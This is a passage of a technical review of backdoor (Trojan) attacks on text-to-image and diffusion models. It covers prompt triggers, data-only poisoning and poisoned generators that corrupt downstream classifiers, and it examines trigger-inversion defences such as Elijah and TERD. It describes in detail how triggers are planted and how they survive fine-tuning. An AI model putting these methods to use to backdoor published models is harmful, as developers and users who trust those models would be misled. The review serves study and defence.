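Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information, but their experiments don't isolate that difference. The patch is the same in every example and the network learns it from real altered images, whereas an object or style varies between examples and the network learns it only from another network's predictions. Training the style attack directly on real watercolours would better test whether semantic changes are slower to learn.

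A single model can also hold all three Trojans, each with its own trigger. ASR was then 98.1% for the landscape patch, 61.8% for changing dogs to cats and 72.9% for the black and white style, each within four percentage points of the rate when that Trojan was inserted separately. FID was 13.49, slightly higher than for the worst single Trojan.

### Ordinary words as triggers, and further fine-tuning

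An invisible character is a convenient trigger because ordinary prompts almost never contain one. Zhai and colleagues also tried the phrase "I love diffusion", which is made of common words, and at first the patch appeared even when a prompt contained only some of them. They fixed this by changing the prompts in the regularisation loss. Half the time the training code put some of the trigger words at the front of the prompt, and otherwise it inserted the whole phrase elsewhere. In the examples they show, the patch then appears only if the prompt begins with the full phrase. They report no success or false-alarm rates for this version.

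People who download a text-to-image model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, which might erase a Trojan. Zhai and colleagues took a model with the landscape patch and trained it on clean data for another 10,000 steps. The mean square error in the patch region was 0.068. They call this low and take it as evidence that the Trojan is robust.

That error is above even the looser limit, 0.05, that *DiffSafeMerge* uses to define success. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. The average could come from a mixture of intact and missing patches, or from every patch having become blurred. An ASR after fine-tuning would have distinguished these cases, but Zhai and colleagues report only the error. The result shows that some of the Trojan's effect survives, but not how much.

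Fine-tuning removes the Trojan much more effectively when the defender knows the trigger. When Zhai and colleagues added the trigger to the start of some captions and paired these with normal images, the error quickly rose to that of a clean model. Inserting the trigger at random positions weakened the Trojan only gradually. A defender who recovers the trigger therefore also needs to find out where it belongs in the prompt.

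### How the targets compare with TrojDiff's

TrojDiff's triggered model always draws from the same target distribution, but in a text-to-image model the rest of the prompt still affects the target. If the prompt describes a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella, the object attack should produce a cat sitting in an upturned umbrella. The target distribution therefore differs for every prompt, and the attack is better described as a change to the user's request.

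The pixel target is the closest to a D2I attack because the patch is always the same. But the patch covers only a sixteenth of the image, and the rest varies and follows the prompt, so comparing whole images would not reveal the repetition as easily as it would with TrojDiff's Mickey Mouse.

The object target resembles an In-D2D attack, since cats are varied and the model could already draw them. But it needs a dog in the prompt to replace, and the attack's training gives no reason to expect a cat when a prompt with the trigger asks for a bowl of fruit. It is also easier to notice than a surplus of horses, because a user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see at once that something is wrong, though they may well assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

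The style target has no counterpart in TrojDiff, whose targets are either a class of images or a single image. It fixes only the style of the picture and leaves the content to the prompt.

BadT2I does not test the Out-D2D outcome with any of its targets either. A class outside the training data is easy to identify for a model trained only on CIFAR-10, but much harder for one trained on a huge collection of web images. An attacker could still teach such a model a private design or an unknown person's face, which would be a closer equivalent to TrojDiff's handwritten eights.

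ASR also doesn't measure whether the picture still matches the rest of the prompt, which matters only for this kind of attack. A cat without the umbrella would count as a success. Zhai and colleagues therefore also use the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare the triggered picture with the whole altered prompt. For objects and styles, the score rose during training and levelled off at about 8,000 steps.

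### Attacks outside the denoising network, and newer models

Some attacks reach similar results without Trojan training of the diffusion process. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) changes only the text encoder. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) also changes only the encoder, and uses a sentence structure instead of a word as its trigger. To make the trigger specific, the attack trains the encoder to behave normally on versions of the trigger sentences with words swapped, added or removed. Other attacks use personalisation methods that teach a model a new concept from a few pictures, or edit the model's weights directly, as *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does.

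Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022. It has one text encoder and a U-Net, a convolutional network, as its denoising network. Many newer image models use a transformer instead and learn by flow matching. In its simplest form, flow matching mixes image and noise in a straight line,

x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε

with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction ε − x_0. This fits the common form with a(t) = 1−t and b(t) = t. If an attacker sets c(t) = t, the correct prediction for a Trojan sample with target y is ε + δ − y. An ordinary flow-matching sampler that follows this direction from ε + δ arrives exactly at y, so a noise trigger would not need a modified sampler. BadT2I's losses for objects and styles would carry over too, because they only compare the predictions of two networks.

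The algebra doesn't show how many steps or examples such an attack would need, or how often it would succeed. Zhai and colleagues write that BadT2I applies to any conditional diffusion model, but they tested it only on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and their success rates may not hold for a transformer.

Newer models also complicate attacks on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has three text encoders, so if an attacker alters only one, the other two still encode the original prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies lightweight attacks on models with several encoders.

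## Attacks that do not need control of the starting noise

Anyone who can type a prompt can activate BadT2I, but TrojDiff and BadDiffusion have no effect until someone gives the model noise or an image that contains the trigger. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement the main weakness of noise-triggered Trojans. They argue that attackers cannot access the starting noise of a model on a victim's own machine, so these attacks "have little practical value" however faint the trigger is. They consider a Trojan a realistic threat only if ordinary use can activate it, at a rate the attacker controls.

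### The odds of an accidental trigger

Clean noise is very unlikely to activate a Trojan by chance, as TrojDiff's patch trigger illustrates. On CIFAR-10, the trigger is a white square of about 3 × 3 pixels, or 27 values across three colour channels. In Chen and colleagues' Trojan noise, each of these values has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A value drawn from clean noise has a probability of 0.106 of falling within two standard deviations of that mean (between 0.7 and 1.1). The probability that all 27 values do so is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. Even generating a billion images a second, a service would take around six billion years to produce one match.

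This test is strict, because only 28% of Trojan noise would pass it. If the limit is three standard deviations, 93% of Trojan noise passes, but the probability that clean noise passes is still only about 3 × 10⁻²². The network might respond to an even looser match, but TrojDiff would still need its own sampler. For the blended Hello Kitty trigger, which lowers the spread of all 3,072 values in the image, the probability that clean noise passes is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

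### How a trigger can still reach the model

The objection is strongest for a model that draws its own noise and takes no other outside input. Some services may let users supply the starting noise, and an attacker could then submit Trojan noise. Choosing the random seed is not enough, because a 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ starting points, and even by the looser test there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of them matches the patch.

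BadDiffusion also works when the trigger is in the initial image, as Wei and colleagues note and Chou and colleagues showed in their repair tests. Inpainting, for example, starts with a picture submitted by a user, and the model fills in a missing part.

This only partly answers the objection, because whoever submits the picture also receives the result. To harm someone else, an attacker could post a damaged photograph that contains the trigger and wait for others to repair it, or use a company's service to produce an offensive image and then publicise it.

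An attacker who puts the trigger in the prompt does not need to control the starting noise, because text is the normal input of a text-to-image model. An attacker can also use no trigger and make the model produce faulty images in ordinary use, as in the three studies below.

### Altering only the images and captions

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether altered training data alone could corrupt a diffusion model. They left the loss, the noise and the sampler unchanged.

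As in *BadNets*, the attacker chose a target class, added a pattern to some images from the other classes, and gave those images the target's caption. For example, a dog with a black and white square on it might get the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". Images of real garbage trucks kept their correct captions and had no square. The square was a tenth of the image size. A second version used a faint Hello Kitty over the whole image instead.

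Pan and colleagues trained a class-conditional DDPM on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (fifteen classes of 200 images each). At a poison rate of 10%, the models' FID for prompts other than the target was at most 0.14 higher than that of normally trained models.

The target prompt gave very different results. At a poison rate of 10% on ImageNette, they asked for 1,000 garbage trucks:

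- 54.0% of the images showed something else, with the square.
- 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square.
- 0.5% showed something else, without the square.
- 26.1% were normal garbage trucks.

The square therefore appeared in 73.4% of the images. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification" and point out that 73.4% is far above the poison rate of 10%. But the poison rate is the wrong baseline here, because all the altered images have the same caption and so make up a much larger share of that caption's examples. If p is the poison rate among the other classes, N_t the number of real target images and N_nt the number of images in the other classes, that share is

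p·N_nt / (p·N_nt + N_t)

With ten classes of equal size and p = 0.1, this is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The table shows the same comparison for both sets of photographs. The training shares come from the formula and assume classes of equal size.

| Data set, poison rate | Square in training images with the target caption | Square in generated images | Of which wrong object | Of which right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
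| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The amplification is real, but the factor is between 1.5 and 2.2, not seven. Miscaptioned training pictures would also account for most of the wrong objects. If 47% of the pictures captioned "garbage truck" show something else, a model that learns its data faithfully will generate something else about 47% of the time. The observed figure is 54.5%.

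The square also appears on about 43% of the garbage trucks that the model draws correctly, although no truck in the training data had it. A partial explanation is the sampler's guidance, which strengthens whatever distinguishes a caption from an empty prompt, and the square occurs only with the target caption. This is consistent with the finding that stronger guidance increases the amplification.

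At a poison rate of 1%, most generated images with the square show the right object. From about 5% upwards, wrong objects become more common. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

They also tested the pattern and the false captions separately. When trained on false captions without a pattern, the model generated wrong objects and no square. When they added the pattern to correctly captioned images of the target class, the model generated the right objects, and the pattern again appeared more often than in the training data.

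The result is not a Trojan in the usual sense, since the model's input contains no hidden trigger. The square, which would be a trigger for a classifier, is part of the output here, so anyone who asks for a garbage truck can see that something is wrong. To hide the fault better, an attacker who controls only the training data would have to put a trigger in the captions, which worked for the patch in Zhai and colleagues' comparison runs.

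A comparison of BadT2I with data-only poisoning suggests that control over the loss helps the attacker but is not essential. Pan and colleagues tested both methods on adding a patch and replacing dogs with cats. At a poison rate of 50%, BadT2I added the patch to 87.6% of the images, with an FID of 13.1. Data-only poisoning added it to 76.0%, with an FID of 15.2.

### What the amplified pattern offers defenders

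Because the pattern is more common in the generated images than in the training data, it should be easier to detect there. Pan and colleagues tested three existing poisoned-image detectors on both sets, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.252. With the Hello Kitty pattern at a 5% poison rate on ImageNette, the detector STRIP scored 0.873 on the training data and 0.990 on the generated images.

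This is a slow way to check a data set, since each training run took about 24 hours on four graphics cards. It can also reveal that the data contain a pattern without identifying the altered training images, so a defender would still have to search for the pattern in the original data.

Pan and colleagues also propose that a developer who suspects a data set is poisoned could train a diffusion model on it, generate a new data set and train the classifier on that instead. In the table, ASR is the share of test images with the pattern that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. WaNet is a trigger that slightly warps the image.

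| Data set, pattern | Poison rate | ASR, original data | ASR, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNette, square | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 1% | 64.6% | 1.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 1% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, WaNet | 1% | 90.0% | 29.6% |

The paper emphasises that ASR falls below 2% at a poison rate of 1%, which is true for all three patterns on ImageNette but only for the square on Caltech15. The defence also reduces the classifier's accuracy on clean test images, by 2.5 to 7.6 percentage points on ImageNette and 8.8 to 12.5 on Caltech15. A defender would not normally know the poison rate, so would not know whether the method was likely to work.

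A diffusion model can also itself classify an image, by choosing the class name that gives the lowest error when it predicts the noise in the image. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the ASR was 62.4% against this kind of classifier and 99.4% against an ordinary one. With 5% poisoning, the difference was much smaller, at 97.0% and 100%. Ignoring the 10% of values with the highest errors reduced the 97.0% to 39.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about three points.

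### A generator that spoils some of its images

Aiken and colleagues study the opposite risk, that generated images introduce a fault into a classifier whose developer trusted them. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a diffusion model for a narrow but sensitive task, such as making pictures of road signs. A developer downloads it to enlarge a training set, so the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine. The model works normally for most classes but corrupts some of the images it generates for one class, and a classifier trained on those images becomes faulty.

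They tested this on CIFAR-10 and two sets of traffic signs. GTSRB contains German signs in 43 classes of very unequal size. CALISA, which they compiled themselves, has 40 balanced classes of Canadian and US signs, with 1,000 training images in each. They marked the poisoned images with a magenta square of 8 × 8 pixels because software could count it easily. The generator produced images with the square that showed either the requested class, one other class, or any class.

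The table gives results for ordinary use, with no trigger in the starting noise. Each cell lists the DDPM figure, then the DDIM figure. The FID change is relative to a clean model, and ASR is for classifiers trained on the generated images.

| Data set | Spoiled images show | Share of the class spoiled | FID change | Classifier ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one other class | 28.5%, 18.0% | +0.22, +3.00 | 90.6%, 69.7% |
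| CIFAR-10 | the right class | 8.8%, 10.2% | +0.19, +3.16 | 96.5%, 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | any class | 15.0%, 11.7% | −1.79, +1.76 | 95.0%, 69.4% |
| GTSRB | one other class | 22.3%, 21.9% | −1.03, +0.22 | 80.3%, 98.5% |
| GTSRB | the right class | 11.5%, 10.9% | −1.00, −0.30 | 28.4%, 17.6% |
| GTSRB | any class | 6.2%, 7.8% | −0.81, +0.90 | 98.5%, 79.0% |
| CALISA | one other class | 2.7%, 3.9% | −0.33, −0.12 | 100%, 53.8% |
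| CALISA | the right class | 11.7%, 13.3% | −0.29, −0.39 | 64.4%, 28.6% |
| CALISA | any class | 18.4%, 14.8% | −0.20, −0.11 | 86.9%, 96.5% |

In the clean baselines, ASR was 0.7% to 11.6%, so the classifiers clearly inherited the fault in most cases. Spoiled images of the right class passed it on less reliably for the traffic signs. They would also be the hardest to notice if the mark were less conspicuous, because their labels are correct.

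Very few spoiled images can be enough for the attack to succeed. At a rate of 2.7%, a CALISA training set of 40,000 generated images contains about 27 of them, and the classifier trained on it had an ASR of 100%. With DDIM, the rate was higher (3.9%), but ASR was only 53.8%. Differences like this suggest that results vary a good deal between training runs or samplers, and Aiken and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

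They describe the effect on FID as negligible in all cases. This is fair for DDPM and CALISA, but less so for CIFAR-10 with DDIM, where FID rises by up to 3.16. With four other fast samplers, it rises by 4.6 to 6.3 on GTSRB. A user might notice such a rise by comparing the score with a clean model's, but a user with only the attacker's advertised score could not make that comparison.

Clean test accuracy gives little sign of the attack. It falls by at most 2.2 percentage points on the traffic signs. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text reports a loss of about 12%, but its results show a loss of 0.8 to 4.7 points.

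The method failed to achieve one of its aims. When the spoiled images showed one other class, the classifier was supposed to make a mistake only if the square appeared on a particular kind of object, but the square also changed the classifier's answers for other objects. Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method is not yet suitable for such selective attacks on classifiers.

### A pattern in a whole class

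*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also attacks classifiers through synthetic data, but more simply. The generator draws the right object for every prompt, but adds a pattern to its images of one class. A classifier trained on these images can learn to associate the pattern with that class. At test time, an attacker adds the pattern to an image of something else, and the classifier assigns it to the target class.

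To build such a generator, Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on correctly captioned images, with the pattern added to either all or half of those in the target class. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated and real images. The real images were clean, so the pattern appeared in at most half of the classifier's target-class images, or 5% of its CIFAR-10 training set.

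They tried five patterns from research on classifiers. SIG (a regular wave across the image) and LC are simple patterns. Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail. U-COMBAT is their own version of COMBAT, with one pattern for the whole class. The table compares ASR on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisons the classifier's data directly and when the pattern comes through the generator.

| Pattern | All target images: direct | All: through generator | Half of target images: direct | Half: through generator |
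|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

When all the target images carry the pattern, SIG and LC remain fully effective after passing through the generator, while the finer patterns become less effective. When only half the target images carry it, the generator reproduces the pattern less consistently and the attack success rate (ASR) falls for all five patterns, most sharply for LC.

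The developer has little reason to suspect anything. Classifiers trained with the poisoned generators' images were between 94.2% and 94.6% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.8% without synthetic data. The generators' FID was between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 for a clean generator. The scores are similar partly because they cover all ten classes together, nine of which are clean. A separate score for each class would probably be more sensitive.

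Lu and colleagues' classifiers learn the Trojan even though all the poisoned images show the right object. This also qualifies the defence by Pan and colleagues, who argue that a generated image with the pattern does not harm a classifier if it shows the right object. The likely difference is how often the pattern appears in the target class. At a 1% poison rate it may be too rare to matter, but when it appears in half the images of a class, a classifier can learn to identify the class by it.

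Fine-tuning a large public model takes less compute than training one from scratch, but the attack was less successful this way. When Lu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with COMBAT on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ten ImageNet classes, ASR was only 2.5% and FID rose to 79.21. They attribute this to the model's earlier training, its compressed image format and the smoothing caused by denoising. After changing both the pattern and the loss to counter these effects, they reached an ASR of 46.5% with U-COMBAT and an FID of 24.84, compared with 23.07 for a clean fine-tuned model. With SIG, ASR was 63.7%.

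These figures are close to the 51.6% and 66.8% from training from scratch, but the comparison is not quite fair because they made the patterns stronger at test time for the fine-tuned model, by a quarter for SIG and by a factor of 2.5 for U-COMBAT.

The attack also worked where real data were scarce, which is when developers have the most reason to use synthetic images. With no real training images, ASR reached 60.3% for SIG and 64.5% for U-COMBAT on CIFAR-10. In another test, with five real images and 800 synthetic ones per class, the synthetic images raised the classifier's clean accuracy by more than 10%, and the Trojan remained effective. Two standard defences for classifiers, one that removes inactive neurons and one that searches for a trigger, did not solve the problem in the fine-tuned setting.

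### Which settings are realistic

Of these attacks, the fine-tuned version of the Data-Chain Backdoor best matches how people already work. The attacker only has to publish a modified Stable Diffusion, which is routine, and the developer completes the attack by generating images and training a classifier on them. Aiken and colleagues' scenario has the same advantage, but it is less clear why a developer would need a stranger's generator for GTSRB or CIFAR-10 when the original photographs are public. The scenario makes more sense for subjects with few public images.

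Both attacks still require someone to put the pattern into an input, but that input goes to the finished classifier instead of the generator. A coloured square could be a sticker on a road sign, and Gu and colleagues showed with a Post-it note that a physical trigger can work. A faint pattern over a whole image is much harder to reproduce on a real object, so it mainly suits systems that accept uploaded files.

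Data-only poisoning requires the least access, but the attacker must supply a large share of one class's examples. This can be a small number of pictures in a small collection such as Caltech15, where a 5% poison rate means altering about 140 of 3,000 images. A developer who gathers a few thousand captioned pictures from the web without checking them could plausibly collect that many altered ones. However, a quick look at the images with the target caption would expose the false captions. These experiments also do not show how many pictures an attacker would need in a collection of billions.

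For an attacker who wants a particular image on demand, a prompt trigger is more practical than any of these methods. Noise triggers are realistic mainly when the attacker can also submit noise or images, or change the code that runs the model.

In all three studies, the researchers planted the Trojans themselves. The section on such attacks in Wei and colleagues' September 2025 survey also describes research attacks and includes no case of a Trojan in a publicly distributed diffusion model. This is weak evidence that none exist, because none of the three studies was designed to examine published models. An FID check would not necessarily have revealed a Trojan, and a developer whose classifier failed on a marked road sign might never trace the fault to the generator.

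## How Elijah and later methods recover a hidden trigger

A defender who has a suspect model's weights can look for a Trojan before anyone uses it. Trigger inversion does this by searching for an input pattern that makes the network behave as a Trojaned one would. An, Chou and colleagues posted the first such method for diffusion models, *Elijah*, in December 2023. The team included Chou, Chen and Ho, who designed BadDiffusion.

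### Why classifier defences do not carry over

Inversion methods already existed for classifiers. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, searches for the smallest pattern for each label that makes the classifier assign that label to images of other classes. In a clean classifier for cats and dogs, changing either label to the other takes a fairly large pattern. If a tiny pattern is enough to make the classifier label dogs as "cat", "cat" is probably the attacker's target.

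A diffusion model has no class labels for a defender to try one by one, and no images of a victim class to add a candidate pattern to. The defender also cannot count how often a pattern succeeds, because success means producing a target the defender does not know. A ten-class classifier has only ten possible targets, whereas a diffusion model that generates 32 × 32 colour images with 256 brightness levels per colour channel has about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

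There are too many possible patterns to try one by one, so the search has to follow a gradient. But computing a gradient through the whole DDPM sampler means backpropagating through a thousand runs of the network, which takes a great deal of computation.

### The search in Elijah

Elijah avoids this cost by using only the first sampling step, t = T. The network's input there is pure noise, so the defender needs no images. The search looks for a pattern τ that minimises

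L(τ) = ‖ E[ ε_θ(ε + τ, T) ] − λ·τ ‖

where E is the average over draws of clean noise ε, and λ is 0.5. The loss is small if shifting the noise by τ shifts the network's average output by half of τ.

A network with a BadDiffusion Trojan responds to its trigger this way because it learns to predict the noise plus c_t times the trigger. At the last noising step, the formula for c_t gives 0.5025. An and colleagues found their value by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and keeping the one that gave the best detection, not by deriving it from the formula. Truong and Le (2024) later supplied the derivation in *PureDiffusion*.

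*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a coefficient of 0.5 as a compromise between the values for BadDiffusion, which it gives as 1, and TrojDiff, which is 0. The value given for BadDiffusion is a mistake, as the correct one is almost exactly 0.5.

A clean network should respond differently. At step T the input is almost pure noise, so the best prediction is to repeat it. If the network does this for shifted noise too, its average output moves by the whole of τ. The training objectives of the attacks give other values for the trigger:

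| Model | Share of the shift in the average output at step T |
|---|---|
| Clean | about 1 |
| BadDiffusion | about 0.5 |
| VillanDiffusion, trained for DDIM | about 1 |
| TrojDiff | about 0 |

These are the values for an ideal network, but they help to explain where Elijah works well and where it struggles.

The loss is also near zero for τ = 0 in any model, because the average output for clean noise is zero. The formula does not exclude this trivial solution, so the result depends on where the search starts and how long it runs. Elijah starts from random values between 0 and 1 and makes 100 updates for a DDPM.

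### From a pattern to a verdict

Elijah next generates 16 images from noise shifted by τ and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, so a low score means the images are alike. Total variation measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means the images are smooth. A Trojaned model should score low on both, since it produces copies of a real picture. A clean model was not trained on noise with this shift, so it should produce varied or noisy images.

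A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then labels the model as clean or Trojaned. An and colleagues trained it on clean models and on models Trojaned by attacks other than the one being tested. They also tried a simpler rule that needs only clean models. It sets the cut-off for each score at the level that would wrongly flag 5% of those models.

The Elijah paper tested 151 clean and 296 Trojaned models, including DDPMs, score-based models and latent diffusion models, with 13 samplers in all. The table shows the random forest's results and the effect of Elijah's removal step. The FID change appears to be relative, so +0.10 would mean a rise of 10%.

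| Attack | Models | Detection accuracy | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −1.00 | +0.04 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −1.00 | +0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | Score-based, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −0.96 | +0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −1.00 | −0.31 |
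| VillanDiffusion | Fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −1.00 | +0.17 |

The simpler rule did nearly as well, with between 92% and 100% for each score and attack.

Elijah can detect that a model contains a Trojan without recovering a trigger that works. Jiang and colleagues measured both detection and trigger recovery when they compared Elijah with their own method, Diff-Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 models with a BadDiffusion Trojan, Elijah's detection was perfect, but its recovered triggers produced the target only 56% of the time. On CelebA-HQ models with a VillanDiffusion Trojan for fast samplers, detection was again perfect, but the recovered triggers never produced the target.

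In the CelebA-HQ test, the random forest must have relied on something other than the target image. It may have detected a difference in how the clean and Trojaned models were trained, and if so, it might fail on models from another source. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 models, Elijah's accuracy in the same comparison was only 62%, and its recovered triggers worked 9% of the time.

The ideal values would predict poor recovery for these models. A VillanDiffusion Trojan for DDIM passes on the whole shift at step T, just as a clean network does, so this step contains almost no trace of the trigger. It is therefore hard to attribute An and colleagues' 100% accuracy on the same kind of attack to trigger inversion.

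### Removal by retraining

Once Elijah has a trigger, it retrains the model to ignore it. The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the suspect network, ε_f, and minimises the sum of three losses:

‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + the ordinary training loss

The first trains the network to respond to shifted noise the way the frozen copy responds to the same noise without the shift. The second preserves the network's response to clean noise.

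Retraining with only these two losses disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates but left the rest of the Trojan in place. When An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target.

They therefore added the ordinary training loss on clean images, and ASR fell to zero within five epochs. When they fine-tuned a Trojaned model on 10% of the real training images with this loss but not the other two, ASR stayed close to 1.

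The defender can do this without the original images, because images that the suspect model generated from clean noise worked as well as the same number of real ones. This helps anyone who has downloaded a model without its training data.

The attack success rates apparently refer to the attacker's own trigger. Given what happened with the two-loss version, a more demanding test would be to search the repaired models again for any other pattern that still produces the target.

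### How far this reaches with TrojDiff

TrojDiff's network predicts only ε, so the shift is present in its input but not in its output. For the true shift μ, Elijah's loss is about half the length of μ, which is no lower than a clean network's loss for the same pattern. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't steer the search toward the real trigger.

Mo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 models with a TrojDiff Trojan, the average distance between Elijah's recovered trigger and the real one was 22.60. They blended all their triggers at γ = 0.6, so no value in μ exceeds 0.4 in absolute value, and the norm of μ is at most 0.4·√3072 ≈ 22.2. If they measured the distance from μ, a guess of all zeros would have been closer on average.

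Yet An and colleagues detected these Trojans with 98% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that when the target was a single image, the triggers Elijah recovered produced it every time. One possible explanation is that Elijah finds a weakened version of the trigger. As the pattern grows from nothing to full strength, the share of the shift in the output has to fall from about 1 to about 0, so it passes through 0.5 at some intermediate strength. Elijah's loss is low there, and the network may already treat some of the noise at that strength as Trojan noise. None of these teams tested this idea.

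An and colleagues also do not state which sampler they used when running the model on the shifted noise in Elijah's algorithm. This adds uncertainty because a defender who did not know about the attack would not have TrojDiff's own sampler.

Removal is puzzling for a similar reason. The first removal loss pushes the average output for shifted noise to zero, but a TrojDiff network's average output is already zero. The reported fall in ASR must therefore come from something else, such as the difference in spread between the two kinds of noise or the other losses.

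An and colleagues appear to have tested only the D2I outcome. The one TrojDiff target they name is Mickey Mouse, and their ASR counts images that are close enough to a given picture, which would not work if the target were a whole class, such as horses. Jiang and colleagues also describe Elijah's removal method as limited to D2I attacks.

### Similar images and varied images

The uniformity score suits a D2I attack because 16 copies of the same Mickey Mouse image have almost no distance between them. It suits an In-D2D attack less well. If the target class is horses, the 16 images show different poses, colours and backgrounds, and two photographs of horses can differ as much pixel by pixel as a photograph of a horse and one of a lorry.

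Comparing what the pictures show would only partly solve the problem, because a clean CIFAR-10 model can also generate horses. With DDIM, the starting noise determines the image, so some shifts in the noise may favour horses even in a clean model. A defender who finds such a shift still has to decide whether someone planted it.

Handwritten digits are an easier case because the sevens that Mo et al. and Jiang et al. used for their Out-D2D models are fairly similar even in pixel distance.

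A defender can avoid this problem by judging the recovered trigger instead of the images, as TERD does, or by using a similarity measure that rates images of two different horses as similar, as Diff-Cleanse does.

### A loss that does not depend on the attack

Mo and colleagues designed TERD around the fact that the right value of λ differs from one attack to another and the defender does not know which attack to expect. They remove λ by subtraction. For a candidate trigger r, they draw two samples of noise, ε_1 and ε_2, add r to both, and calculate the network's prediction error for each:

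e_i = ε_θ(x_t(ε_i, r), t) − ε_i

In a BadDiffusion model, both errors equal c_t·r when r is the real trigger. In a TrojDiff model, both are zero. The difference between the errors is zero in either case, so TERD minimises

‖e_1 − e_2‖ − λ'·‖r‖

The second term, with a small weight λ', favours larger patterns and so counteracts the empty solution r = 0.

A clean network might also score well on this loss. If it passes on the whole shift, both errors equal r and cancel for any pattern. Mo and colleagues argue that the search ends close to zero in a clean model, and their tests support this, but the loss does not guarantee it.

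TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. The first makes 3,000 updates using only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the unknown target hardly affects x_t and random noise can replace it. The second makes 1,000 more updates at both the noisiest and the cleanest steps, using an estimate of the target obtained by running ten DDIM steps from the current trigger. Without the second stage, TERD recognised only a third of clean models as clean.

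The verdict then depends on how far the recovered Trojan noise is from clean noise. For TrojDiff, TERD also estimates γ, the standard deviation of the noise. For each value in the image, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a mean r and a standard deviation γ compared with clean noise, this is

d = ½ · ( r² + γ² − 1 − ln γ² )

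A white pixel in TrojDiff's blended trigger has r = 0.4 and γ = 0.6, so d is about 0.27. Even for a mid-grey pixel, where r = 0, d is 0.19 because the spread is narrower. A blended trigger therefore raises the average of d over the whole image. A patch leaves most values of d at zero and makes a few very high, which raises the variance. TERD checks both the average and the variance of d.

This test uses no generated images, so their variety does not affect it. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues tested 120 Trojaned models for each attack. For TrojDiff, they tested all three outcomes with two triggers each, using 20 models per combination. TERD classified all the clean and Trojaned models correctly.

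The TrojDiff result is available only as an average over the three outcomes (horses, digits and Mickey Mouse), but because that average is 100%, each outcome must also have scored 100%. With 40 models per outcome and no errors, the true miss rate for each could still be as high as 7%. The average distance from the real trigger was 4.26, compared with 22.60 for Elijah, though the distance could differ between outcomes.

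Elijah did much worse in Mo and colleagues' comparison than in its original tests. In the TrojDiff test, it labelled every model as Trojaned, including the clean ones. In the BadDiffusion test, it recognised all the clean models but only 52% of the Trojaned ones. The comparison's labels are easy to misread because it counts a correctly recognised clean model as a true positive.

The same detector cannot recognise every clean model in one test and none of the same models in another, so something else must have changed between the tests, such as the clean models or the way Elijah generated images. The training data may also have contributed. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's detector on five clean models and 50 BadDiffusion models with one trigger-target pair. If they used the same small set for Elijah, its random forest was trained on far fewer clean models than in An and colleagues' experiments.

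TERD's search took between 11 and 24 minutes on one graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train the CIFAR-10 models.

### Searching for a loss of variety

Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the finished images to search for the trigger. It generates a batch of images from noise shifted by a candidate trigger and encodes them with CLIP's image encoder, which places pictures with similar content close together. It then adjusts the trigger to make the images more alike. This method requires no assumption about how the network's output shifts, and images of two different horses can count as similar.

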